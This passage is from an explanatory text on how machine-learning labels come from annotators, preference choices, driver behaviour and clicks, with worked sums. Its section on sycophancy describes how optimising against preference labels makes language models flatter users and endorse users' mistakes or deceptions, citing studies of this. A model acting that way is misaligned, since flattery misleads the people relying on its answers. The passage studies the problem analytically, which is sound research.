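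Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how closely such judgements follow people's beliefs. They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. For posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, ratings of how racist the posts were correlated at −0.57 with the raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, so differences in belief can account statistically for about a third of the variation between raters. The belief that hate speech does harm correlated at 0.53 with the same ratings. The raters' race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness and white raters 3.59.

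The associations were much weaker for posts in African American English. Raters with more racist beliefs were only slightly more likely to call these posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and Black and white raters did not differ clearly in how offensive they found them. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Conservative raters in this study found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

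Sap and colleagues also examined whether such beliefs carry over into a trained model. They compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores the toxicity of text. For the prejudiced posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot. The comparison also does not show who labelled the program's training data, so it is weak evidence about how the pattern arose, much weaker than the evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels.

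A developer can avoid assuming a single correct answer by keeping the individual answers and training a model to predict their distribution, or how a particular group would answer, as Sap and colleagues recommend. But a program that must either remove a post or leave it up still has to turn that distribution into one decision.

### Facts and verdicts

Annotators from the same pool can give different labels when the question changes. Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

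Some workers saw a picture of a dog and said whether each feature was present, without knowing about any rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, recording a violation if a worker had ticked at least one feature. Other workers read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. In the stop sign example, this would be like asking some people whether the wheels stopped turning and others whether the driver broke the law.

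In all four settings, the workers who judged features produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two kinds of label differed significantly for 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among meals on which the feature judges often disagreed with each other, the figure was 63 per cent.

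Some of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the ticks. If a worker has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly ticking each of three features, the chance of at least one wrong tick is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Someone who gives a single verdict can make only one mistake. But the workers who judged violations also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which the combining rule cannot explain.

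Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. The feature judges might have lacked context, since a skirt can seem short for an office but not for a party, so a third group judged the features after learning the setting for the clothes, meals, dogs or comments, but not the rule. A significant gap remained. The verdicts also did not change significantly when people were asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it, or when they were asked about the features first. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. A mistaken verdict about a dog could leave its owner without a home, while a mistake about the dog's size only makes the description inaccurate.

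The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and compared their predictions on new items with the verdicts of people who had judged violations. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

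This loss is an error only if the verdicts are accepted as the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues accept them because such a system is meant to reproduce human judgements of violations. A landlord who thinks people are too lenient about large dogs might prefer the stricter model, but should still know that the strictness came from the wording of a question. The size of the gap may differ in practice, since the rules were fictional and the researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present.

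### What an instruction leaves out

An instruction can convey only what its author can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement can be expressed this way. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories and jokes, acceptances of academic papers and decisions to merge program code. People made these judgements for their own purposes, so the records are behavioural traces rather than annotations, but they bear on what any written guideline could convey.

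Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which texts people preferred in each of 42 tasks. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, and had a language model score each text against them. The third trained a model directly on the texts and judgements as well as the criteria.

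A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792, which means the criteria captured 57 per cent of the model's gain over guessing. The share was about 85 per cent for votes on jokes and 61 per cent for the acceptance of academic papers. In mathematics, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answers the askers would accept, while written criteria such as a brief, clear argument did better.

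More criteria would probably not have closed the gap for stories. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 0.668. The quality of the criteria is a more serious worry, because they came from language models or existing guidelines and no expert wrote any for the study. An experienced fiction editor might state some of what they missed. The fully trained model may also have picked up patterns unrelated to merit, although the researchers removed many, such as the time of posting. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the remaining gap reflects tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state.

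If people have preferences they cannot explain, annotators who follow a written guideline exactly will leave out part of what people value. One response is to drop the criteria and ask annotators which of two texts is better. This may recover only some of what was missing. Spangher and colleagues expect people who are being observed to fall back on preferences they can explain.

### Choosing between two answers

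A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person preferred. In language-model training, an annotator typically reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices, and the model gives each answer a numerical score. The loss that connects scores to choices usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

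The model gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that A beats B in proportion to their strengths:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Strengths must be positive, but a neural network can output any number. So let the network output a score r, and set s = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Applying the logarithmic loss from the stop-sign example to this probability gives

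loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. If she does, the loss is 0.37. If she picks B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the answer she did not pick, which is 0.69 if she picks B and 0.31 if she picks A. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probabilities or the loss, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

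If 7 out of 10 annotators prefer A, the loss is smallest when the difference is log(7/3), about 0.85. The difference therefore measures how consistently people choose A, which may not match how much better A is. If everyone notices a trivial improvement in layout, the difference is large. If half the annotators miss a dangerous mistake in a medical answer and choose at random, while the other half catch it, annotators choose the correct answer only 75 per cent of the time. The same formula serves as a general model of noisy human choice.

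### How a slight taste becomes a habit

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known habit that models learn from preference labels. It includes agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion as well as praising poor work. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that annotators choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer log(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher.

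Developers next use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For the standard penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let the original model flatter in 20 per cent of its answers. With β = 1, the new model flatters in 23 per cent. With β = 0.1, the 0.2 points become an exponent of 2, which multiplies the odds of flattery by more than seven, and the share rises to 65 per cent. With β = 0.05 it reaches 93 per cent. With no penalty at all, the highest score wins every time, and the model always flatters. The annotators' taste is the same throughout, and the difference comes from how hard the developers optimise for it.

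Flattery can also outweigh accuracy when annotators find it hard to check the facts, and an annotator with only fifteen seconds is unlikely to check much. Suppose annotators prefer the correct answer to a difficult question only 52 per cent of the time. Correctness then adds log(52/48), or 0.08 points, to an answer's score, less than half as much as flattery. If the two effects add up, a flattering wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one.

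In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose in real preference data. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels were probably not its only source.

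People still seem to prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the models of that year endorsed users' conduct considerably more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. They would probably have rewarded flattery if they had been giving preference labels, and ordinary users might do the same when they rate answers.

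When a model labels data using rules that people wrote, people contribute the rules rather than the individual labels, and one badly chosen sentence in those rules can affect every label. Where the rules are vague or don't cover a case, the labels depend on what the labelling model learned in training, including any preference for flattery it learned from earlier annotators.

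## Labels taken from what a driver does

A behavioural label is one that a developer computes from a record of what someone did, without anyone stating a judgement. Collecting such labels from drivers takes little extra work, because people drive anyway. But a driver is trying to get somewhere, not answering a developer's question as an annotator does. She may turn the wheel because the road bends, because she wants the next exit or because there is a pothole, and the car records the same kind of number each time. The developer therefore has to decide what the turn shows about the scene in front of the driver.

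Developers get labels from what a driver does in three ways. They can train a model to output the driver's action, use the car's route to label an image of the road, or treat the driver overruling the software as a sign that the moment is worth recording.

### The action as the label

In behavioural cloning, a developer trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation, then lets the model act on its predictions. A famous early example, ALVINN, was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version without a human driver, using simulated road images, each paired with the correct direction of travel. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly at a sharp real bend, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate simulator.

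Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes how he replaced the simulator with a person at the wheel. The network received a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 outputs, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. While someone drove at about 4 miles per hour, the program paired each image with the direction in which that person was steering. It spread the label over several outputs, giving each one the target value

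exp(−d²/10)

where d is its distance, counted in outputs, from the driver's direction. An output that matches the driver exactly has a target of 1, its neighbours 0.90 and the next ones out 0.67. Two slightly different views of the road therefore need only slightly different answers, which makes them easier to learn. After about five minutes of this, the network could drive by itself, including on stretches of road it had never met, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

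A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the record of her driving contains no examples of how to get back there. Once the network steers, its small errors carry the van to places the driver never went. Pomerleau's program therefore shifted every image sideways in software, seven times to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering label to match.

Another problem was that the network forgot how to take curves during long straight stretches. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them in each round. The program removed the ten examples the network matched most closely and five others at random. The random removals kept the driver's mistakes from accumulating. If the driver briefly steered the wrong way, the network could never learn to match that example, so a rule that removed only well-learned examples would have kept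 it indefinitely.

### One frame and its steering angle

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia applied the same idea with far more data and computing power in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They recorded about 72 hours of driving, most of it in New Jersey, and asked the drivers to pay full attention but otherwise drive as usual. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while the car's internal network supplied the steering angle. The label was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero, and left turns have negative values.

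In one frame of an invented example, the driver is holding the car in a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres, so the label is −0.01. Given the middle camera's image, a half-trained network outputs −0.006. The loss is the squared difference, 0.004² or 0.000016, and training adjusts the weights to move the output towards −0.01. The label doesn't mark the road's edges, but when Bojarski and colleagues showed their trained network an unpaved road, its internal activity traced the road's outline. When they showed it a forest, the activity was mostly noise.

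At the same instant, the right-hand camera records roughly what the middle camera would have seen had the car been further to the right. If training paired this image with −0.01, the network would learn to follow the bend while staying off centre. Bojarski and colleagues instead used a label that would bring the car back to the right position and heading within two seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time. An additional curvature c moves it sideways by about c × 30²/2, or 450c metres. To recover half a metre, c must be about 0.0011, so the label becomes −0.0111. (This simplified sum restores the position but not the heading.)

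The corrected label, −0.0111, combines what the driver did with the engineers' assumption that the car should be where the driver had put it, so nobody actually steered at that value. The engineers knew the assumption was only roughly true, since for their simulator they marked the lane centre by hand in case the drivers had strayed from it. The idea of side cameras goes back to the project's first experiments, when engineers fixed three GoPro cameras to a car's bonnet with suction cups, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

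On a typical drive from Nvidia's office, the 2016 system steered about 98 per cent of the time, and it covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway without the driver taking over. The 98 per cent excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted six seconds of human control for each intervention. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98 per cent would mean one about every five minutes. That is impressive for 72 hours of data, but far from a car that drives itself.

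They had trained only on frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane. This also avoided a weakness of squared error. Suppose that at a fork half the drivers steer at −0.02 and half at +0.02. If the network outputs a, its average loss is

½(a + 0.02)² + ½(a − 0.02)² = a² + 0.0004

which is smallest at a = 0. The network goes straight on, towards whatever stands between the two roads, although no driver did so. ALVINN's row of outputs could in principle show a peak for each road, and its program steered by the centre of the highest peak. With a single number for the steering angle, there is nowhere to record that drivers made two different reasonable choices.

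### The route as the label

Barnes and colleagues raised this objection to networks that output steering directly, saying it was unclear how they would cope where a car could take several paths. They used the driver's route to label the image and left the choice between routes to a separate planning program. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Measure where the front wheels touch the ground, relative to the camera.
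2. Choose a frame and work out from the later frames how the car moved, until it has travelled more than 60 metres.
3. Project the wheels' later positions back into the chosen frame, and mark the strip between them as path.
4. Project the points that a laser scanner detected on obstacles into the same frame. Mark each of those pixels, and everything above it, as obstacle, even where it covers the path.
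5. Mark everything else as unknown.

For the third step, the place of a wheel in the image after k frames is

K × G × c

where c is the wheel's position relative to the camera, G describes how the camera moved over those k frames, and K is the camera's rule for turning points in space into points in a picture.

The fourth step is necessary because the picture shows one instant while the route takes several seconds to drive. If a van was ahead when the camera took the picture, it had probably moved on by the time the recording car reached that spot. Without the laser scanner, the strip of path would cover the van in the picture, and a model could learn to classify vans as road surface.

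Barnes and colleagues trained one network on 49,980 images from Oxford and another on 24,443 from KITTI, a set of driving recordings made in Karlsruhe. They tested the Oxford network against labels made from further drives by the same procedure as the training labels. The score was the area where the network's marking and the label overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered. For the path, it was 77 per cent at night and 85 per cent under cloud. The score shows how well the network predicts where an Oxford driver went, which could differ from where she should have gone.

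The network trained on driven routes was tested on KITTI against lanes that people had marked by hand. Of the pixels it marked as path, 93 per cent lay in the lane, and it found 60 per cent of the lane. The same kind of network trained on 95 hand-labelled images scored 78 and 40 per cent. The first network had about 250 times as many training images, so the comparison mostly shows how much one can gain from labels that take little work to produce. It also missed some of the lane because its labels cover only the strip the car drove over, which is narrower than the lane.

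Every training image has a single path marked, but at junctions the trained network often marked several. A likely explanation is that drivers took different exits from junctions that look alike, and a network that labels pixels can mark two exits without averaging them into one path between them. The evidence for the extra paths is a handful of example pictures, because Barnes and colleagues had no correct answers to score them against.

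### What a driven path asserts

A path label shows only that someone drove there. Drivers cut across bus lanes and clip kerbs, and the procedure marks those places as path too, even though driving there may not be allowed. The unknown area includes the next lane, the oncoming lane, the pavement and the ditch, so a place where the driver could lawfully have gone gets the same label as one where she would have crashed. Barnes and colleagues keep this area marked as unknown and leave the planning program to decide whether a car should enter it.

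In *Learning Where to Drive by Watching Others*, Bautista, Fuchs and Ommer label drivable surface from dashcam videos. Their program plays the videos backwards and follows patches of ground that any visible car has driven over, so the labels also come from drivers other than the one recording. It takes its examples of undrivable surface from patches that no car drove over and from the cars themselves. An empty side road that nobody entered during the clip can therefore be labelled undrivable.

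On Cityscapes, a collection of street images with hand-made labels, training on where people drive raised an untrained network's overlap with the true road surface from 33 to 70 per cent without using any of the hand-made labels. Most of what nobody drives on is presumably buildings, sky and pavement, so drivable surfaces wrongly labelled as undrivable may be fairly rare. But these errors will tend to fall on surfaces that people could use but seldom do, such as hard shoulders, which a car may need to recognise in an emergency.

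Tsutsui and colleagues, who computed their labels from texture and position, rely much less on the driver's behaviour. They look for road in the lower middle of the image because there is always driveable surface under the car. The driver contributes only by keeping the car on that surface, so towing the car along the same streets would have produced much the same labels.

The method works well. A network trained on these labels reached an overlap of 0.835 on Cityscapes, compared with 0.853 for one trained on hand-made labels and 0.720 for marking the bottom half of every picture as road. Hagendorff cites this work for labels made from driver behaviour, but gives a better example in another passage. There, developers of self-driving cars collect labels from a person's steering, acceleration and braking, either during manual driving or when the person disagrees with the autopilot.

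### The takeover as a marker

A person supervising software that drives a car can object to its driving by taking over. The Autopian analysed a video of a driver named Gerber using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. The car was approaching a stop sign at 36 miles per hour. Some part of the system seemed to have detected the sign, which appeared on the dashboard display, but the car did not slow down. Gerber braked, which switched the software off, and the car stopped just short of another vehicle.

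A takeover shows that the driver preferred her own control to the software's at that moment. She may have been responding to danger, but people also take over because they are impatient, the ride is uncomfortable, or they have changed their minds about where to go. The takeover also prevents anyone from observing what the software would have done a second later, so a nervous driver's needless takeover may look just like one that prevented a crash.

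The driver's next action is a poor label for how to drive. Gerber's braking shows how to make an emergency stop after software has failed, but the software should learn to start slowing down much earlier. For that, a developer needs recordings of people approaching stop signs normally, or a simulation. Gerber's takeover is more useful for marking which few seconds of video to examine.

A disagreement between the driver and the software can mark a moment even when the person is driving throughout. An unofficial account, *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, describes a "shadow mode" in which the software works out what it would do without controlling the car, and flags moments when the driver does something it did not predict. This would produce many more markers, but a flag shows only that the two differed, not that either was wrong. If the software would have waited for a gap in traffic and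 the driver takes a slightly earlier one, both choices may be fine.

Developers with large fleets need a way to choose which driving data to collect. According to third-party notes on *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, the company's cars can supply 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is boring, so triggers in the cars pick out what to collect.

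The triggers make dangerous moments more common in the data set than in actual driving. As an invented example, suppose the software is about to do something dangerous in 1,000 out of a million ten-second clips. Drivers take over in 900 of these, and in another 5,100 clips for harmless reasons. If the developer keeps only the 6,000 takeovers, dangerous moments make up 15 per cent of the data set, compared with 0.1 per cent of the driving. A model trained only on these clips might brake far too readily.

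The usual correction is to keep a sample of ordinary clips as well and weight each clip in the loss by

1 / (probability that the developer kept it)

If the developer keeps one in a hundred of the 994,000 clips without a takeover and counts each kept clip a hundred times, the weighted data set has about the same proportions as the original driving. But weighting doesn't help the developer find the 100 dangerous moments that drivers missed. The sample would contain about one of them, with nothing to distinguish it from uneventful driving. A developer may also want rare events to count for more than their share, and then mainly needs to know how large this deliberate skew is.

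The mix of takeovers also changes with the software. Fortune (2025) reported crowd-sourced figures showing that the distance between critical interventions on highways rose from 85 miles under earlier versions of FSD to 724 miles under a newer one. If those figures are right, the same mileage now produces about an eighth as many critical takeovers, and many of the older takeovers record failures of software that is no longer in use.

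Drivers also decide where to switch the software on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier written to support European approval of FSD, acknowledges that traffic, weather, time of day and road complexity could affect this choice. Tesla raises this as a limit on its safety comparisons, but it also applies to training data. If owners drive manually where they trust the software least, the hardest places may produce the fewest takeovers.

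### What current systems add

In the same dossier, Tesla describes the core of FSD as a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Like ALVINN, the network takes in camera images and outputs steering. According to the notes on Elluswamy's talk, it outputs two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration. Its input is about two billion tokens, covering 30 seconds of video from seven cameras together with maps, sound and the car's motion, compared with ALVINN's 960 input values. An input this large contains many patterns that could happen to predict a driver's action, and the notes accordingly list finding the correct causal ones among the main difficulties.

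Developers now put much of their effort into supplying what recorded driving lacks. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports that Elluswamy presented simulation by neural networks as central to Tesla's approach, alongside the amount of data. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), by Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance systems, explains one way to use such a simulator. They use recorded human driving to build an environment in which their driving model practises. One version alters recorded images to show the view from a new position. The other uses a world model, a network that generates what the camera would see next. In both, the driving model's own steering determines what it sees afterwards, so it encounters the errors it actually makes rather than the few fixed errors that Pomerleau's shifted images and Nvidia's side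 cameras taught a network to recover from.

One recent method begins with behavioural cloning on driving logs and then searches the logs for rare, dangerous events. A world model generates variations on each event, and the driving model practises on them through reinforcement learning. A single near miss can become hundreds of training situations, most of which no one ever drove. The driver's log supplies the scene, but a reward function scores the responses to it. Nvidia, which used 72 hours of driving data in 2016, has since moved in a similar direction. In early 2026 it presented a world model, a large data set and an open-source driving agent as one set of tools.

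A planner can be trained without using the driver's actions as labels. *ZTRS* (2025) describes one that learns from rule-based rewards rather than human trajectories. Without demonstrations to imitate, a developer depends more heavily on having a reliable simulation, which reinforcement learning requires. People still shape the planner's behaviour through the rules, much as people who write guidelines shape a machine's annotations.

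### Rolling stops and the speed of traffic

One public example of a learned traffic habit comes from August 2023, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive with a test version of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that this version learned from videos of people driving. Musk said it had no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was in the car with Musk, said Tesla had analysed data and found that only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs.

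The figure comes from a spoken remark about a company's own data, with no definition of a full stop, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, a model that matched drivers' frequencies would almost never stop, and a developer who wanted 10,000 examples of full stops would have to search about two million approaches. Software that obeyed the stop sign would also disagree with nearly every driver, so a program that flagged every disagreement would wrongly make it look as if the software had failed.

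Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari does not report how, but Tesla could have added many more examples of full stops to the training set. Musk also said in the same broadcast that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, which suggests that Tesla was already choosing its examples. If the training came before the broadcast, it had not fully worked. Teslarati reported that an official study was meanwhile considering whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy habits such as creeping at stop signs.

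A car can miss a stop sign for reasons other than copying drivers' habits. In Gerber's case, the car passed a stop sign at 36 miles per hour. Drivers who roll through a sign do so at walking pace, so this looks more like a failure to act on the sign than like imitation. The United States road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), wrote to Tesla in December 2025 about an investigation into whether FSD detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings and responds to them properly. To tell such a failure from a copied habit, an investigator would have to look at how the car behaved on the approach to the sign, and preferably at how drivers in the training data behaved there too.

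In the European dossier, Tesla requests an exemption that would let FSD exceed the speed limit it has detected when the surrounding traffic does so, which is close to the human habit. As evidence, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen samples of European driving in which the system went over the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This comparison judges the system's speed by what other drivers do, although matching them may well be safer than holding up a line of faster cars. The dossier does not establish whether the network learned to keep up with traffic from recorded drivers or whether engineers set the speed by a separate rule.

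## Labels taken from clicks, viewing time, edits and keystrokes

A driver's steering is an example of the task a self-driving car has to learn. Clicking on a search result is a different task from ranking the results, so a developer who trains a ranking model on clicks has to treat each one as evidence of a judgement the user never stated. The time someone spends on a video and the words they delete from a draft are also only evidence of unstated judgements.

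### Implicit and explicit feedback

*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) takes its definitions of explicit and implicit feedback from research on search engines. People give explicit feedback when they assess something through an interface made for that purpose, knowing that the system will use their response as an assessment. They give implicit feedback when they act to complete a task of their own, and they may not know that a system is making inferences from their actions. Implicit feedback is therefore a behavioural trace that a developer interprets as a judgement.

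A behavioural trace such as a click usually serves as what Google's developer guide *Datasets* calls a proxy label, which is similar but not identical to what the model should predict. The guide's example is a model that predicts who owns a bicycle. A recent bicycle purchase is a fairly good proxy for ownership, although some people buy bicycles as presents.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a "like". *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2018) gives a thumbs-up as an example of explicit feedback. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) groups likes with clicks and shares as engagement, the behaviour from which platforms infer what people want. I think the classification depends on whom the person is addressing. Someone who likes a friend's holiday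 photograph is mostly communicating with the friend, whereas a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer has no such audience and is closer to a judgement of the answer.

A skipped video is clearly implicit feedback, which makes it hard to interpret. The viewer may dislike the video, but she may also have seen it before or had to get off her bus. Time spent is also hard to interpret. Studies of news readers found that longer reading indicated interest, whereas a study of search found that reading time varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether a document was relevant.

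A rephrased question is ambiguous too. The user may be dissatisfied with the answer, or may have learned a better word from the first results. *The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) treats a switch to a similar query as a sign that the answer did not fully satisfy the user.

The interface affects all of these traces. Schnabel and colleagues had 578 people choose a film to watch, and varied how much the page showed about each film and whether people had to click or hover to see more. They treated a request for more detail as a sign of interest. But people have less reason to request more detail when the page already shows the year, genre and rating, so a person with the same tastes can leave a different record on each version of the page.

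### Why a click is not a verdict

A group at Cornell University compared clicks on search results with people's stated judgements and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased" (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, 2005). The longer journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), describes the experiments. Students used Google to answer ten questions while a device tracked their eyes. Other people later judged how promising each result looked.

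The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result first, so in a second round the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Across the swapped and unswapped pages, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only that one on 34 pages and only the second on 2. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first on 15 pages and only the second on 9. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the students trusted Google's order.

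Clicks also depended on what else was on the page. When the researchers reversed the order of Google's ten results, students clicked further down the list, but the results they chose were worse on average than those chosen from the normal page. A click therefore shows at most that a result looked better than the others the person considered.

The researchers proposed treating clicks as comparisons between results. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, she has probably seen the second and fourth and passed over them. This gives three preference labels: the third result is preferred to the second, and the fifth is preferred to both the second and the fourth. Such labels agreed with the judges 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent between judges.

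This method is biased, however, because it produces a label only when someone prefers a lower result to a higher one, so every label contradicts the existing order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that a model trained on such labels tends to reverse the ranking unless the developer adds a safeguard.

### Correcting for position

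Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel instead estimate how likely people were to notice each result. In the simplest version of their model, people click a result only if they notice it, and whether they notice it depends only on its position:

P(click) = P(notice) × P(click | notice)

Suppose that two results each appear 100 times. People always notice the first, and click it 30 times. They notice the second only 20 times, and click it 10 times. The raw click rates are 0.30 and 0.10, so a naive model ranks the first result higher. Dividing each by the chance of being noticed gives

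first result: 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30

second result: 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

and the order changes. The method is called inverse propensity weighting, because each click counts 1/P(notice) times. It is the same correction that developers can use to rebalance driving clips.

The researchers measured P(notice) without eye tracking. For seven days, they had a live search engine for scientific articles swap its top result with one at a random position among the first 21. If an article gets 30 clicks per 100 showings at the top and 6 per 100 in fifth place, people must notice fifth place about a fifth as often, because the article's appeal hasn't changed. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying all the probabilities by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

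A model trained with this correction on about three weeks of clicks beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison. In simulations where the researchers knew the right answers, more clicks hardly improved an uncorrected model, because the added clicks had the same bias. The corrected model kept improving with more clicks, and its performance approached that of a model trained on complete human ratings.

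The correction adds noise. In the worked case, the second result's 10 clicks could easily have been 7 or 13, and each one counts five times, so its corrected rate is roughly 0.50 give or take 0.15. The first result's rate is 0.30 give or take 0.05. With only 100 showings, the new order could well be due to chance. Developers can limit the noise by setting a floor for P(notice), which caps the weights. With a floor of 0.4, the second result's rate becomes 0.25 and the original order returns. On small data sets in the simulations, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected model without a floor.

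Real logs also violate the assumptions. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt to estimate position effects from a search engine's logs without swapping any results. The estimated chance of a result being noticed should have fallen with rank, but it did not. The suspected reasons include invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and differences in how results looked on the page. The researchers instead used fixed weights, from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth, which they derived from how often people clicked at each position. But people click top results partly because those results are better, so such weights combine the effects of position and quality.

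Weighting cannot correct the click rate of a result that people never see, because its P(notice) is zero and it has no clicks to multiply. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how often people click what they notice, and that rate can be high for a misleading headline.

### When longer visits mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that learns from behaviour to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The paper's mathematical model assumes a platform designed to make people happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

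The model splits a person into two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to each item and, with probability p, goes straight on to the next. The reflective one decides whether to continue only when the impulsive one doesn't go straight on. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. By staying, the person also gives up W per item, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

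A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items, losing W on each. The expected length and net benefit are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit is negative, the reflective side does not open the app. The table uses invented values of v = 1.4 and W = 1.

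| Change in the content | Items she wants | p | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Interests her for longer | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop | 5 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Harder still | 5 | 0.65 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Slightly harder again | 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The visits in the second and third rows are equally long, so a platform that measures only length cannot distinguish them. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, its figures improve until the user abruptly leaves. In this example, her visits are longest just before they stop having any value to her.

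Kleinberg and colleagues allow that if content that is harder to stop is also more enjoyable, benefit and visit length can rise together up to a point and then diverge. To find that point, a platform needs evidence other than visit length.

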